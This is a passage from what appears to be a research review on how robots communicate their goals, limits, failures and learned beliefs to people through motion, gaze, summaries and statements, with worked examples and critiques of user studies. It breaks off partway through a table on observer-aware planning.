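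Each of 147 people then saw one of these summaries. Some saw an agent move around a coloured grid. Others saw it choose between four combinations of two drugs for a simulated HIV patient, based on six blood measurements with disguised names. In the drug task, 78% of people described matching new cases to similar examples, and only one described anything like inferring a goal. People who saw the summary designed for imitation made correct predictions 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing.

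In the grid task, 27% of participants described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The two summaries worked about equally well, with 38% and 37% of answers correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Participants who described inferring rewards got 66% right, while those who described imitation got 27%. This may mean that inferring rewards works better on a grid, or that more capable participants were more likely to use that method and describe it clearly.

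Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task explains the difference. People know how movement on a grid works, so they can plan a route to a goal they have inferred. Few people know how a drug will change six blood measurements, so they could not predict what the agent will do even if they had an accurate idea of its rewards. A summary of a learned policy for an unfamiliar task should therefore include examples close to the cases people will meet. But the summaries in the drug task also differed in form, with one showing 12 separate states and the other showing short sequences. The separate states may have helped partly because they covered more varied cases.

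### Summarising a team of robots

With several robots, people also need to know which robot does what, and in what order. In a search-and-rescue team, each robot may follow its own policy and see only its immediate surroundings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise such a team's behaviour as a Hasse diagram, where arrows between tasks show which must come first.

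Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 treats a victim, and the two then lift a beam together. The algorithm goes through each robot's list of completed tasks, adds an entry to a diagram for every new task, and draws an arrow to each task from the robot's previous one. When two robots share a task, it adds both to the same entry. It then deletes arrows that repeat an order already shown by a longer path. The finished diagram has arrows from the fire and the victim to the beam, but none between the fire and the victim, because the robots' records don't show which of those came first.

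Twenty people answered questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with this method's summaries and 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each robot (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the summaries as more complete than the flowcharts, but not significantly better on the six other qualities, including understanding and trustworthiness. The questions tested whether people could read a summary correctly, which is easier than predicting what the robots will do in a new emergency.

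Larger teams may be harder to summarise. The study showed people the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, but in a simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so no plan was most frequent. Boggess and colleagues also generate written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't and what they do next. The answers use "may" where the order of tasks is uncertain. In a separate study of 21 people, these answers led to more correct predictions than answers that left out the uncertainty.

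### Robots that accept almost any request

Robot foundation models can control a robot through many tasks. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A user can ask such a robot for something it has never tried, so a summary of its past behaviour may not include anything close to the request.

Critical states are also hard to compute for many of these models. A model that learned by imitating demonstrations has no Q-values to compare. The entropy of its action distribution partly reflects how consistently the demonstrators acted, rather than how much the action matters. The demonstrators may all place a cup in the same spot on a table, for example, even though a few centimetres to either side would do just as well.

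In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tested the kinds of information developers already collect. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the others 16 household tasks from real evaluations of three models, including the vision-language-action model OpenVLA. Before watching the robot try each task, participants saw some combination of its estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task and a failure from that similar task.

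Success rates and descriptions of failures both made people feel better able to judge the robot, though success rates had a larger effect. People still valued the descriptions highly, and they wanted both real results from similar tasks and the robot's own estimate for the new task. A description can be more useful than a percentage because it tells people what to guard against, so someone who knows that the robot may drop a vase can be ready to catch it.

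The "estimates" were the measured results for each task, presented as if the robot had predicted them, so the study shows how people respond to accurate forecasts but not whether a robot can make them. Choosing a similar task was also hard to automate. Sheidlower and colleagues tried language models and a measure of similarity between task descriptions, but people chose more consistently.

Even a task that people consider similar can be a poor guide. In one of the study's examples, the robot had an estimated 20% chance of moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, but had succeeded at a similar task 80% of the time. Each figure comes from only five attempts. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 72% for one success in five, and 28% to 99% for four in five. A user who sees only the percentages cannot tell that the difference might be due to chance.

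Showing people a robot's real failures may not lower their confidence for long, because later successes can quickly restore it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Some kinds of failure reduced people's confidence more than others, but seeing the robot succeed restored it. A success straight after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it. If a developer's video shows one failure followed by several successes, viewers may rely on the robot as if an unfixed fault had gone.

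## Showing what a robot cannot do, and why

If a robot grips a cup that is too heavy to lift and then stops, it looks the same as a robot that has crashed or is waiting for permission. The person beside it could restart it, tell it to go ahead or empty the cup, but only emptying the cup would help. To choose correctly, they need to know what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't.

People often misjudge why a robot failed, even when they have watched the whole failure. In the betting study by Violette and colleagues, a robot arm had to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Depending on the video, it pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, froze beside it for 15 seconds, or smoothly moved the wrong object. The researchers asked whether the robot had physical difficulty moving the bottle, and 29% of the 326 viewers gave an answer that didn't match the failure in their video. Most of them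 mistook a freeze or a wrong choice for a physical problem. Some of those who saw the robot put a marker in a mug instead thought it was disobeying.

The apparent cause of a failure also seemed to affect how people bet. On a scale from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot), confidence fell by an average of 3.4 points after the failed grip, 2.5 after the freeze, 1.7 after the marker, and 0.7 when the robot threw away a stapler. It did not fall when the robot threw away a reusable flask. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence that the failures differed was weak (p = 0.068). If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because a robot that throws away the wrong things may need more supervision than one that gets stuck.

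### Inferring the goal and the limit together

Huang treats the robot's goal and its physical limits as a single θ for the observer to infer. In her grid example, the robot starts in the lower left corner, and the dark-blue and light-blue squares are again worth 10 and 1. The dark-grey squares are now walls that cut the robot off from both. The observer doesn't know which blue square is worth more, whether the grey squares are walls, or how many steps the robot's power will last (one to ten, or unlimited). This gives 2 × 2 × 11 = 44 candidates for θ.

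Written out, the likelihood that adds up the robot's unseen actions is

P(ξ | θ) = Π Σ P(a | s, θ) × P(s′ | s, a, θ)

The product is over the steps from each state s to the next state s′, and the sum is over the actions a. The Boltzmann formula for a single action gives the first probability, and the second is zero if θ makes the movement impossible.

This model fails when the robot can't reach either goal. Every action then leads to a total reward of zero, so the robot has no reason to move. The values are also zero if the light-blue square is the better one, so both candidates make every trajectory equally likely. An observer who starts by considering the two candidates equally likely can never give the true one a probability above 1/2, whatever the robot does.

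Huang solves this by assuming that people take closeness to a goal as a sign of wanting it. She adds a small proximity reward for each square:

proximity(s) = the largest value, over all goals g, of r(g) × (1 − distance from s to g / greatest distance from g)

Here r(g) is the goal's reward, and distance is the number of moves, ignoring walls. If the farthest square is eight moves from the dark-blue goal, a square two moves away gets 7.5 and one six moves away gets 2.5. Huang multiplies these values by 0.1, so the robot gets a small reward for approaching the better goal even if it never arrives.

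The trajectory that best conveys θ* goes to the barrier near the dark-blue square and then moves back and forth there. Going to the barrier conveys which goal the robot prefers. The reason it doesn't simply wait there is that a motionless robot might have run out of power. Suppose an observer thinks three explanations are equally likely when the robot is right beside the barrier, with these made-up probabilities for its next step:

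| Explanation | Robot stays put | Robot steps back |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier blocks the way | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nothing blocks the way | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The battery is flat | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot has a high probability of staying put because pushing against the barrier looks the same as resting. If the robot stays put, the observer gives the flat battery a probability of 0.69 and the barrier 0.28. If it steps back, the battery can't be flat, and the probability of a barrier rises to 0.8. If it then returns and steps back again, that probability reaches about 0.94, because a robot with a clear path would be unlikely to turn away from its goal twice.

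In Huang's calculations, one such trajectory raised the probability of θ* above 0.75 and another raised it above 0.95. She got similar trajectories by assuming that people notice which goal the robot's movements point towards. Both results describe simulated observers who make the inference she assumed, so they don't show whether real people interpret closeness or direction this way.

### Moving the elbow when the gripper is stuck

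Unlike the point robot on the grid, a robot arm can signal with its other parts when its gripper can't move. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) use these parts to make what they call an attempt. The gripper stays at the point of failure, while the elbow, shoulder and base move as the gripper would have moved if the task had succeeded. For example, a robot that can't lift a cup keeps hold of it and raises its elbow, and one that can't push a shelf keeps its gripper against the shelf and moves its body forward.

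The planner looks for the motion ξ that minimises

Σ d(m, g) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ_t+1 − ξ_t‖²

while keeping the gripper in place and avoiding collisions. In the first sum, g is the movement the gripper should have made, m is the movement of one of the other body parts, and d measures how badly the two match. The second sum is the smoothness term, which adds up the squared changes in the robot's pose from one time step to the next. Turning a joint by ten degrees in a single step would add 100, while turning it one degree in each of ten steps would add only 10. The parameter λ, which Kwon and colleagues set to 20 in their studies, controls how much smoothness counts.

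For d, they chose what Huang's thesis calls the projection distance:

d(m, g) = −‖m‖ × ‖g‖ × (cos ω)^k

Here ω is the angle between the two movements. Lower values are better, and a large movement in the right direction gives a very negative one. Raising k makes direction matter more than size. At k = 1 the formula is the ordinary dot product with its sign reversed. The exponent k must be odd, because an even power would reward movement in exactly the wrong direction. The studies used k = 3.

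Suppose the gripper should have risen 20 centimetres. The scores for three possible elbow movements are as follows, with lower being better:

| Elbow movement | Squared distance | Dot product | Projection, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm straight up | 100 | −200 | −200 |
| 30 cm straight up | 100 | −600 | −600 |
| 25 cm, at 60° from vertical | 525 | −250 | −62.5 |

The squared distance does not reward making the movement easier to see, and in the pushing task it produced an attempt in which the robot barely moved. The dot product scores a wide slanting swing higher than a small vertical one, and when the robot tried to lift the cup, its elbow twisted in towards the centre. The projection distance avoided both problems. It always rewards a bigger movement in the right direction, but the smoothness term grows with the square of the movement and so discourages extreme ones.

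Kwon and colleagues tried copying the joint angles of a successful lift, but the robot's elbow went down, so it seemed to be doing the opposite of lifting. A bend in the arm that would raise a free gripper can push the elbow down when the gripper stays where it is. In the pushing task, copying joint angles moved the robot away from the shelf, as if it were pulling. The researchers also tried making each body part move as it would have in a successful attempt. This worked for lifting, but in the pushing task the robot swung to its left, because an arm that extends fully brings its elbow inwards.

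Planning an attempt takes half a second if the base stays still and a few seconds if it moves, so a robot could plan one after discovering that it is stuck. The method keeps the repetition from the grid example but replaces the observer model with a rule of thumb that a motion resembling success will convey the goal. Because it doesn't calculate what a viewer will believe, experiments are needed to find out whether viewers understand the motion.

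### What viewers understood

Kwon and colleagues showed videos of the robot's attempts to people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They first had to choose how fast the robot should move and how often it should repeat the attempt. In one study, 60 people saw the same attempt at three speeds, always followed by a return to the starting pose at moderate speed. Of these participants, 58% ranked the fast attempt first. It conveyed the goal about as well as the moderate one (4.3 versus 4.2 out of 5) but made the cause clearer (3.4 versus 3.0), perhaps because the robot seemed to be trying harder.

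Another 60 people compared a single attempt with three in a row. They rated how easily they could tell the goal at 3.4 for one attempt and 4.3 for three, and how clear the cause was at 2.3 for one and 3.1 for three. In both studies, the researchers had already told participants the goal and the cause, so participants were judging how well the motion fitted an explanation they knew, which is easier than working it out.

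The main study tested whether people could do that. Each of its 120 participants saw one of five tasks. For each task, 12 people watched the attempt and 12 watched a robot that repeatedly failed. The second robot reached the object, backed away and returned, at the same speeds and with the same number of repetitions as in the attempt. Earlier researchers had used this kind of repetition to show that a robot was stuck.

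Participants ranked four possible goals. The correct one came first for 95% of those who saw the attempt, compared with 60% of those who saw repeated failure. They also rated how well each goal and each cause described what they had seen. The average ratings for the correct answers, out of 5, were:

| Task | Goal, attempt | Goal, repeated failure | Cause, attempt | Cause, repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
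| Lift a heavy cup | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Open a locked cabinet | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Turn a locked door handle | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Push a shelf that won't move | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Push a shelf sideways | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The attempt helped people identify the goal mainly in the two pushing tasks. A robot that grips a cup is obviously going to lift it, but one that touches a shelf might be feeling it or knocking on it. The attempt improved people's understanding of the cause more evenly across the tasks. Each figure for a task is based on only 12 people, so small differences between the tasks mean little.

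The heavy cup, Kwon and colleagues' introductory example, had the lowest ratings for cause. Even after seeing the attempt, people on average slightly disagreed that the cup was too heavy. They may have expected any robot to be able to lift a cup, whereas a locked door is a familiar obstacle.

The robot's attempt made people less likely to accept three wrong explanations: that it had a mechanical or software failure, that it didn't know how to do the task, and that it was waiting for permission. It didn't significantly change their rating of another explanation, that the robot wasn't strong enough. The researchers accepted this one as plausible because the method isn't designed to rule it out. For a heavy cup, "the cup is too heavy" and "the robot is too weak" amount to the same thing. For a locked door, the explanations call for different responses, since someone who thinks the door is locked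 would fetch the key, while someone who thinks the robot is too weak would look for a stronger one.

At the end, participants compared both kinds of motion side by side. They rated the robot that made attempts as more trustworthy (3.4 versus 2.7) and a better teammate (3.8 versus 2.5), and they were more willing to work with it. Seeing both motions probably exaggerated the difference, because participants then rated the cause of failure as much clearer with the attempt (4.1 versus 1.8), while the gap had been only 0.8 between people who had seen just one of the motions. The extra trust cannot reflect better performance, since both robots failed at the same tasks.

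The method applies only when the gripper cannot advance towards its target. It can't express a failure to grasp or recognise an object, and the robot must already know what has stopped it. The main study also had no group that heard the robot explain the problem, so it doesn't show whether attempting the movement works better than a spoken explanation.

### Adding speech, or using it instead

*ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, came closer to that comparison with a robot shaped like a desk lamp. In one of its six scenarios, a person asks the lamp to go to a place beyond its reach. The plain version moves as far as it can and then says it can't get there. The expressive version hesitates, stretches at its limit, looks back at the person and shakes its head before speaking. Animators and roboticists designed these movements by hand.

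The 21 participants, all recruited within the company, watched videos of both versions. In the three practical scenarios, including this one, the expressive movements made no significant difference to how intelligent or engaging the robot seemed or how willing people were to interact with it. They did make a difference in the three social scenarios, such as playing music. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test whether people understood the robot's limits.

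The comments are more useful than the ratings. One participant said the plain version "seemed to struggle", although it had only reached as far as it could. Ordinary motion may already show both the goal and the problem when a robot can't reach far enough, but it can't when a gripper is stuck on a cup. Another participant disliked the expressive lamp's attempt to gather momentum because it seemed fake. A third thought the extra movement might be fine the first time but would soon make people impatient. Kwon and colleagues had each person watch a few short videos, so the ratings can't show how people would feel about a robot that makes three attempts at every locked door.

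*RFM-HRI* (2026) collected people's suggestions for what a robot that helps them retrieve medical items should do after it fails. They made 674 suggestions after 153 failures, of which 63.9% were verbal, 32.5% nonverbal and 3.6% both. Only 42 of the 431 verbal suggestions were for the robot to explain its state, for instance by saying that it was recalibrating. More were for it to ask for clarification (74) or to acknowledge and correct its mistake (59). These suggestions show what people prefer, and a person may prefer an apology that teaches them nothing about the robot.

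Expressive behaviour can improve how people feel about a robot's failure without fully correcting what they believe about the robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot on construction-style tasks reacted to its successes and failures with facial expressions and sounds. In a delivery task, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly repaired their beliefs about the robot's reliability and capabilities. According to a review passage in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises have similar limits. Their effect depends on the type of failure, and they aren't enough to sustain trust when failures recur or the stakes are high.

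A robot may also stay put because it has something more important to do. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which 38 people played alongside a robot that declined to help them straight away. Trust fell about equally whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot explained. An attempt motion would not be useful here, because nothing is physically stopping the robot from helping.

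A robot can also explain its limits in words before it tries anything. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether robot agents hold back when they should not carry out an instruction. In its sample answers, the robot explains that a chair can't fit inside a mug, or that it can't tell from a picture which cup is warm. The second answer describes a limit of perception, which the robot could not express by moving its arm. The robot must recognise this limit to explain it, so a robot that misjudges its ability to pick out the warm cup will give no warning.

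People can get better at identifying why a robot failed and still have an inaccurate mental model of it. Ramaraj's *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification* describes a 2019 study in which 64 people tried to work out why a simulated tabletop robot had failed in 12 scenarios. Those who could ask the robot questions identified the failure more accurately than those who could not. Their mental models of the robot also improved, but remained inaccurate.

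Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood a failure would be better at judging what else the robot could do, but their study didn't test this. A failed lift sets only an upper limit on the robot's strength. If the robot can't lift a three-kilogram pot, a viewer can infer that it will also fail with a four-kilogram one, but can't tell whether it could lift a two-kilogram one. Seeing it lift a 2.5-kilogram pot would narrow the range much more than watching it fail with the three-kilogram pot again.

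## Showing a human teacher what the robot has learned

What a robot has learned changes with every lesson, whereas its strength stays the same while people work out what it can lift. Suppose someone is teaching a robot how they like their things sorted. The person knows the right reward weights and the robot doesn't, but the person doesn't know what the robot has concluded so far. The θ* that the robot has to convey is now its own belief r(w), the probability it gives to each set of weights w the person might have.

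A teacher who can't see what the robot has learned may keep demonstrating a rule it already knows, and stop before the robot has learned another. Human students help their teachers by nodding, fidgeting or looking confused. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) looked for a robot equivalent that doesn't interrupt the lesson. A robot could also pause the lesson and carry out the task as it currently understands it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares this with a spoken explanation of what the robot is unsure about. The robot could also ask questions, but earlier research found that people can become frustrated when a robot takes control of the teaching.

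### Looking at the expected bin

When the person picks up an object, the robot predicts where they will put it and looks there. It uses the Boltzmann formula to estimate P(a | s, w), the probability that a person with weights w would take action a in state s. The prediction â is the action that maximises

Σ P(a | s, w) × r(w)

where the sum runs over all candidate weights. The robot turns its head, or moves, at a speed that reflects its confidence:

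v = v_max × P(ŝ | s, â) × Σ P(â | s, w) × r(w)

Here v_max is its top speed and ŝ is the most likely result of the action. In a sorting task the result is certain, so the middle factor is 1.

Suppose there is a round bin and a square bin, and the robot considers two rules. Objects go either in the nearest bin or in the bin of the same shape. The person wants them sorted by shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure of the distance rule. It assumes that a person following either rule picks the right bin 90% of the time. The person now demonstrates three square objects that all lie near the round bin:

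| Object | Bin the robot looks at | Speed, as a share of v_max | Probability of the shape rule after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% | 0.69 |
| 2 | Square | 65% | 0.95 |
| 3 | Square | 86% | 0.99 |

The first glance shows the teacher that the robot has the wrong rule, and the last two show that it is learning the right one. But if the teacher had picked up a square object beside the square bin, the robot would have looked at the correct bin at 90% of its top speed whichever rule it believed. Neither the teacher nor the robot would have learned anything new from this demonstration.

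### A model of the teacher

To work out why feedback should help, Huang and her co-workers modelled an ideal teacher who knows how the robot updates its belief but not the robot's initial belief or which features it considers. The teacher keeps a belief about the robot's belief and revises it after every glance and demonstration. The teacher picks the example expected to improve the robot's performance most. Performance is the average probability, across all the objects, that the robot gives to the correct bin.

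Suppose the teacher in the two-bin example thinks the robot probably started with no preference between the rules, and gives a tenth as much probability to a biased robot that is 80% sure of the distance rule. The robot looks at the round bin. An unbiased robot would predict that bin with a probability of 0.5 and a biased one with 0.74, so the direction of the glance raises the teacher's probability for "biased" only from 9% to 13%. The speed is far more informative. The robot turns at 74% of top speed, and the simulated teachers would expect 50% from an unbiased robot, with an error of about 5%, so the teacher is now almost certain that the robot is biased. A real person would have to notice how fast the robot's head turned to draw this conclusion.

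A simpler model teacher tracks one belief about the weights the robot might have, and revises it after a glance only if the glance contradicts the teacher's best guess. In simulations with three bins and 50 objects, feedback helped both kinds of teacher choose better examples when the robot started with a misleading bias. Feedback did not improve learning when the robot lacked a feature it needed, or when it learned separate weights for each bin, because no example could teach those robots the task. In most cases, teachers who got feedback still estimated the robot's performance more accurately, while teachers without feedback greatly overestimated it. The more sophisticated teacher was nearly always right, but it considered only a few kinds of robot, and Huang and colleagues had included the true kind among them.

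### Teaching a virtual learner

In the online study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects arranged in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants had to use as few examples as possible. They taught the task first without feedback, then with a character that moved towards the bin it predicted for an object and said the object belonged there. Some characters started with no bias, some strongly favoured the closest bin, and some couldn't take shape into account.

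Participants rated how well the character had learned each rule, and the researchers subtracted its actual performance from the rating. Feedback made these ratings significantly more accurate for both rules when the character was unbiased (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001), and for the shape rule when it couldn't perceive shape (p < 0.0001). People also demonstrated more outer-ring objects to the characters that had trouble with the shape rule (p < 0.0001). Judging from the published statistic, feedback accounted for about 27% of the variation left after allowing for differences between people.

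With feedback, the biased character learned better, the unbiased one learned about as well as without it, and the one that couldn't perceive shape learned worse. People gave the last one more examples as they tried to teach it the shape rule, until they realised it was impossible. They were less happy to teach it again, but they had a better idea of what it couldn't do.

The statistical evidence for learning is weaker than it looks. The analysis has 1,925 degrees of freedom, but 87 people each teaching twice give only 174 final scores, so it must have counted repeated measurements from the same lesson as separate evidence. Everyone also taught without feedback first, so they had more practice by the time they received it. The researchers chose this order because people who saw the feedback first would have already known how the character learned when they taught without it.

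Varying the speed made no significant difference to how well people taught. People who saw the character move at a constant speed found it easier to know when to stop teaching (p = 0.006), but they tended to overestimate how well it had learned the shape rule, possibly because they took the constant speed as a sign of steady confidence.

### When people misread the gaze

Seventeen students then taught the same task to a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms and a movable head. The robot started biased towards the closest bin, and its only feedback was to turn its head towards the bin it predicted. The researchers didn't explain this, to see whether people would understand it on their own.

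Nine participants correctly interpreted the robot's look at a bin. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the lesson, since a look down at the bin in front of it resembled a nod. Mistaking the look for a nod is risky because the teacher may believe the robot is agreeing when it is looking at the wrong bin.

With feedback, the nine who understood the gaze demonstrated more outer-ring objects (p < 0.02), and the robot learned better (p = 0.01). Their estimates of what it had learned became more accurate only for the inner-ring rule. The other eight showed none of these improvements, although they had also taught the task once before. This suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the benefit. However, the groups are small, and the people who worked out the gaze may have been better at learning from a second attempt.

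The eight who misread the gaze still said it was easier to tell what the robot knew (p = 0.049) and when to stop teaching (p = 0.036). As with familiarisation, people felt they understood the robot better but showed no measurable improvement. Almost nobody in either group noticed the changes in speed, which carry most of the information for the ideal teacher. Huang suggests telling people what the gaze means or making it more human-like, but tested neither.

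### Motion that shows which goal the robot has inferred

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out which object they want and helps them reach it. These systems are mainly for people with motor impairments. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot is helping them reach, so they have to keep steering even when it has identified the right object.

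Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapt legible motion to this problem. The robot has no goal of its own to reveal, so it reveals its best guess at the user's goal, g*. It scores each possible movement a by

L(a) = log P(a | s, g*) − log [the highest P(a | s, g) for any other goal g]

where P is the Boltzmann probability that a user with that goal would make the movement. With two goals, the best-scoring movement is the one that gains the most ground on g* compared with its rival. The robot maximises λL(a) minus the distance that would remain to g*, so λ sets how much clarity counts. It considers only directions within a cone around the direct route, which limits the exaggeration.

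The robot's confidence determines how strongly it pushes. In the studies, the final movement was a weighted average of the user's and the robot's, and the user's share was

0.6 − 0.4 × c × n

The factor c rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's confidence in g* rises from 60% to 100%, and n rises from 0 to 1 as the arm approaches the object. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

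This rule makes it hard for the user to tell how sure the robot is. A fully confident robot halfway through the approach (c = 1, n = 0.5) leaves the user a share of 0.4, and so does a robot that has arrived beside the object with 80% confidence (c = 0.5, n = 1). The robot also exaggerates the direction of its motion as much when it is unsure as when it is confident.

In a computer simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two goals that lay close together. Each trial stopped halfway for questions, and after a further trial at each setting participants rated the system from 1 to 10:

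| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot understood their intention | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the goal it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive the robot was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without the legibility term, people did little better than chance at naming the robot's guess. Some found the robot too assertive at the highest setting, which may be why the collaboration rating stopped rising.

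Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible help reduced their joystick input by 27% (p = 0.004) and raised their intuitiveness rating from 5.1 to 8.3, but trials took 12% longer. The researchers didn't stop the arm to ask what people thought it had inferred, because that might have been unsafe.

Neither study examined what happens when the robot is confidently wrong. If the robot's guesses were usually right, a participant who took any decisive motion as a sign of understanding would have scored almost as well as one who paid attention to the direction of the motion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a confident mistake might be easier to see but harder to overrule, because the robot's share of control grows with its confidence.

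### Correcting what the teacher thinks the robot knows

A robot's gaze or movement shows what it believes, regardless of what the teacher already thinks. The robot can also try to predict and correct the teacher's mistakes about its beliefs. To do so, it needs a second-order theory of mind, which here means a model of what the teacher thinks the robot believes.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses a card-sorting game to test a learner that tells its human teacher what it has understood. The teacher might have to convey that red cards go in one bin, blue cards in the other, and green cards in either. Many teachers would keep showing red and blue cards, because these resemble the rule, and forget to show that shape and number don't matter. The learner compares the teacher's choices with those it would expect from people with such biases. When it detects a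 likely misunderstanding, it makes an "understanding statement". For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule concerns colour, but that the rule could still concern shape. It then adds an ordinary statement of what it thinks or is unsure about.

The researchers analysed data from 30 people, who each taught three learners. One learner used understanding statements. The other two gave pairs of ordinary statements, one at moments the model selected and the other at random. After understanding statements, people's next cards were more informative, relative to the best card available, than after either kind of ordinary pair (p < 0.003 for both). The differences were about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

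Evidence that people stopped teaching at a better time was weaker. They used somewhat fewer cards with understanding statements than with ordinary pairs given at the same moments (p < 0.044), but the overall difference between the three learners was not significant, and neither was the difference in how many cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule. People rated the feedback from the learner with understanding statements as more useful but were no more confident that they knew what it had understood. An understanding statement puts a rival rule beside the intended one, so some of the benefit may come from this contrast rather than from the learner's model of the teacher.

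### When someone else has taught the robot

A teacher's picture of the robot can also go out of date. If one member of a family teaches a robot to set the table on Monday and another corrects it on Thursday, the first may later repeat what the second has already taught. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, call this teacher-model drift. (The paper came out in August 2026, ahead of its conference.) In their simplest case, each lesson eliminates some weights outright and the rest stay equally likely. The drift is then

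D = log₂ (weights the teacher thinks the robot still considers / weights it actually considers)

This is the KL divergence again, measured in bits, with the robot's belief as the truth and the teacher's model as the approximation.

Suppose the robot is choosing between eight places for a cup, and a second teacher narrows them to the two that are behind and to the right of the plate. The first teacher still thinks there are eight, so the drift is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. If the first teacher now teaches that the cup goes on the right, they expect the lesson to halve the possibilities, but it eliminates none. The robot can prevent this wasted lesson by showing two table settings, one with the cup on the right and one with it on the left, and marking the first as preferred. The first teacher then knows the robot has learned that the cup goes on the right, so the drift falls to 1 bit and they can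 teach something else.

The robot chooses the pair of settings that is consistent with its own belief and rules out as much of the teacher's outdated model as possible. A simpler robot would report its average belief. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) had already introduced questions that help a robot learn while revealing what it has learned, but the robot chose those questions, whereas here the person chooses what to teach.

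In simulations with four alternating teachers, the number of rounds the robot needed to learn the weights well grew in proportion to the number of features. It needed about 0.8 rounds per feature with perfectly informed teachers, 0.95 with teachers who got targeted statements, and 1.1 with teachers who got none. A robot that chose its own questions needed 1.6. Reports of the average belief helped with ten features but not with 20 or more.

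The benefits were smaller with people. Each of 101 people recruited online taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the true weights when it made targeted statements than when it made none (by 0.30 standard deviations, p = 0.006) or reported the average (by 0.24, p = 0.018). If the differences between conditions are roughly normally distributed, an effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people did better with targeted statements than with none.

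The final belief also depends on the co-teacher, who always knew exactly what the robot believed, so a fairer test of the statements is how much the participants' own lessons improved the robot's choices. By this measure, targeted statements beat no statements (0.24, p = 0.038) but were not significantly better than reports of the average (0.07, p = 0.48). Mirenzi and Admoni also asked participants after each turn how much the robot had learned about each object. Comparing those answers with the robot's actual belief would show directly whether the statements made the robot more transparent, but the published results cover only what the robot learned.

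## The cost of communicating through behaviour, and its use to mislead

A robot that makes three attempts at a locked door, or leans out on its way to a bottle, spends time and energy that it could have spent on its task. Huang's score does not count this cost. A designer can include it by having the robot maximise a combined objective:

task reward + λ × [log b′(θ*) − log b(θ*)]

The weight λ sets how much task reward the robot will give up for a given improvement in the observer's belief. Suppose a self-driving car has seen a pedestrian at a crossing and is going to stop, but the pedestrian gives this a probability of only 0.5. Braking late costs the car one second and raises the probability to 0.6. Braking early costs 2.5 seconds and raises it to 0.95. If each second costs one point, the scores are:

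| λ | Brake late | Brake early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −2.50 |
| 1 | −0.82 | −1.86 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.57 |
| 5 | −0.09 | 0.71 |

Early braking becomes the better choice when λ exceeds about 3.3, the point at which λ times the extra gain in log probability (0.46) equals the extra 1.5 seconds. This threshold depends on what the pedestrian already believes. If the pedestrian starts at a probability of 0.9, the same evidence raises it to 0.93 with late braking or 0.99 with early braking, and λ would have to exceed about 23 to justify braking early. A car with λ = 5 would therefore brake early for a doubtful pedestrian and late for a confident one, which is sensible if the car can tell which is which.

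### A general framework and what it costs to solve

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) uses a similar crossing to introduce the observer-aware Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary decision process with a set of types the agent might be, a function that gives the observer's assumed belief after any history of states and actions, and a reward that can depend on that belief. The types can be goals, intentions or capabilities. The belief function is often Bayes' rule, but it can be any rule.

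By changing only the reward, a designer can get several kinds of behaviour that researchers had studied separately:

| Behaviour | Belief that the reward favours |
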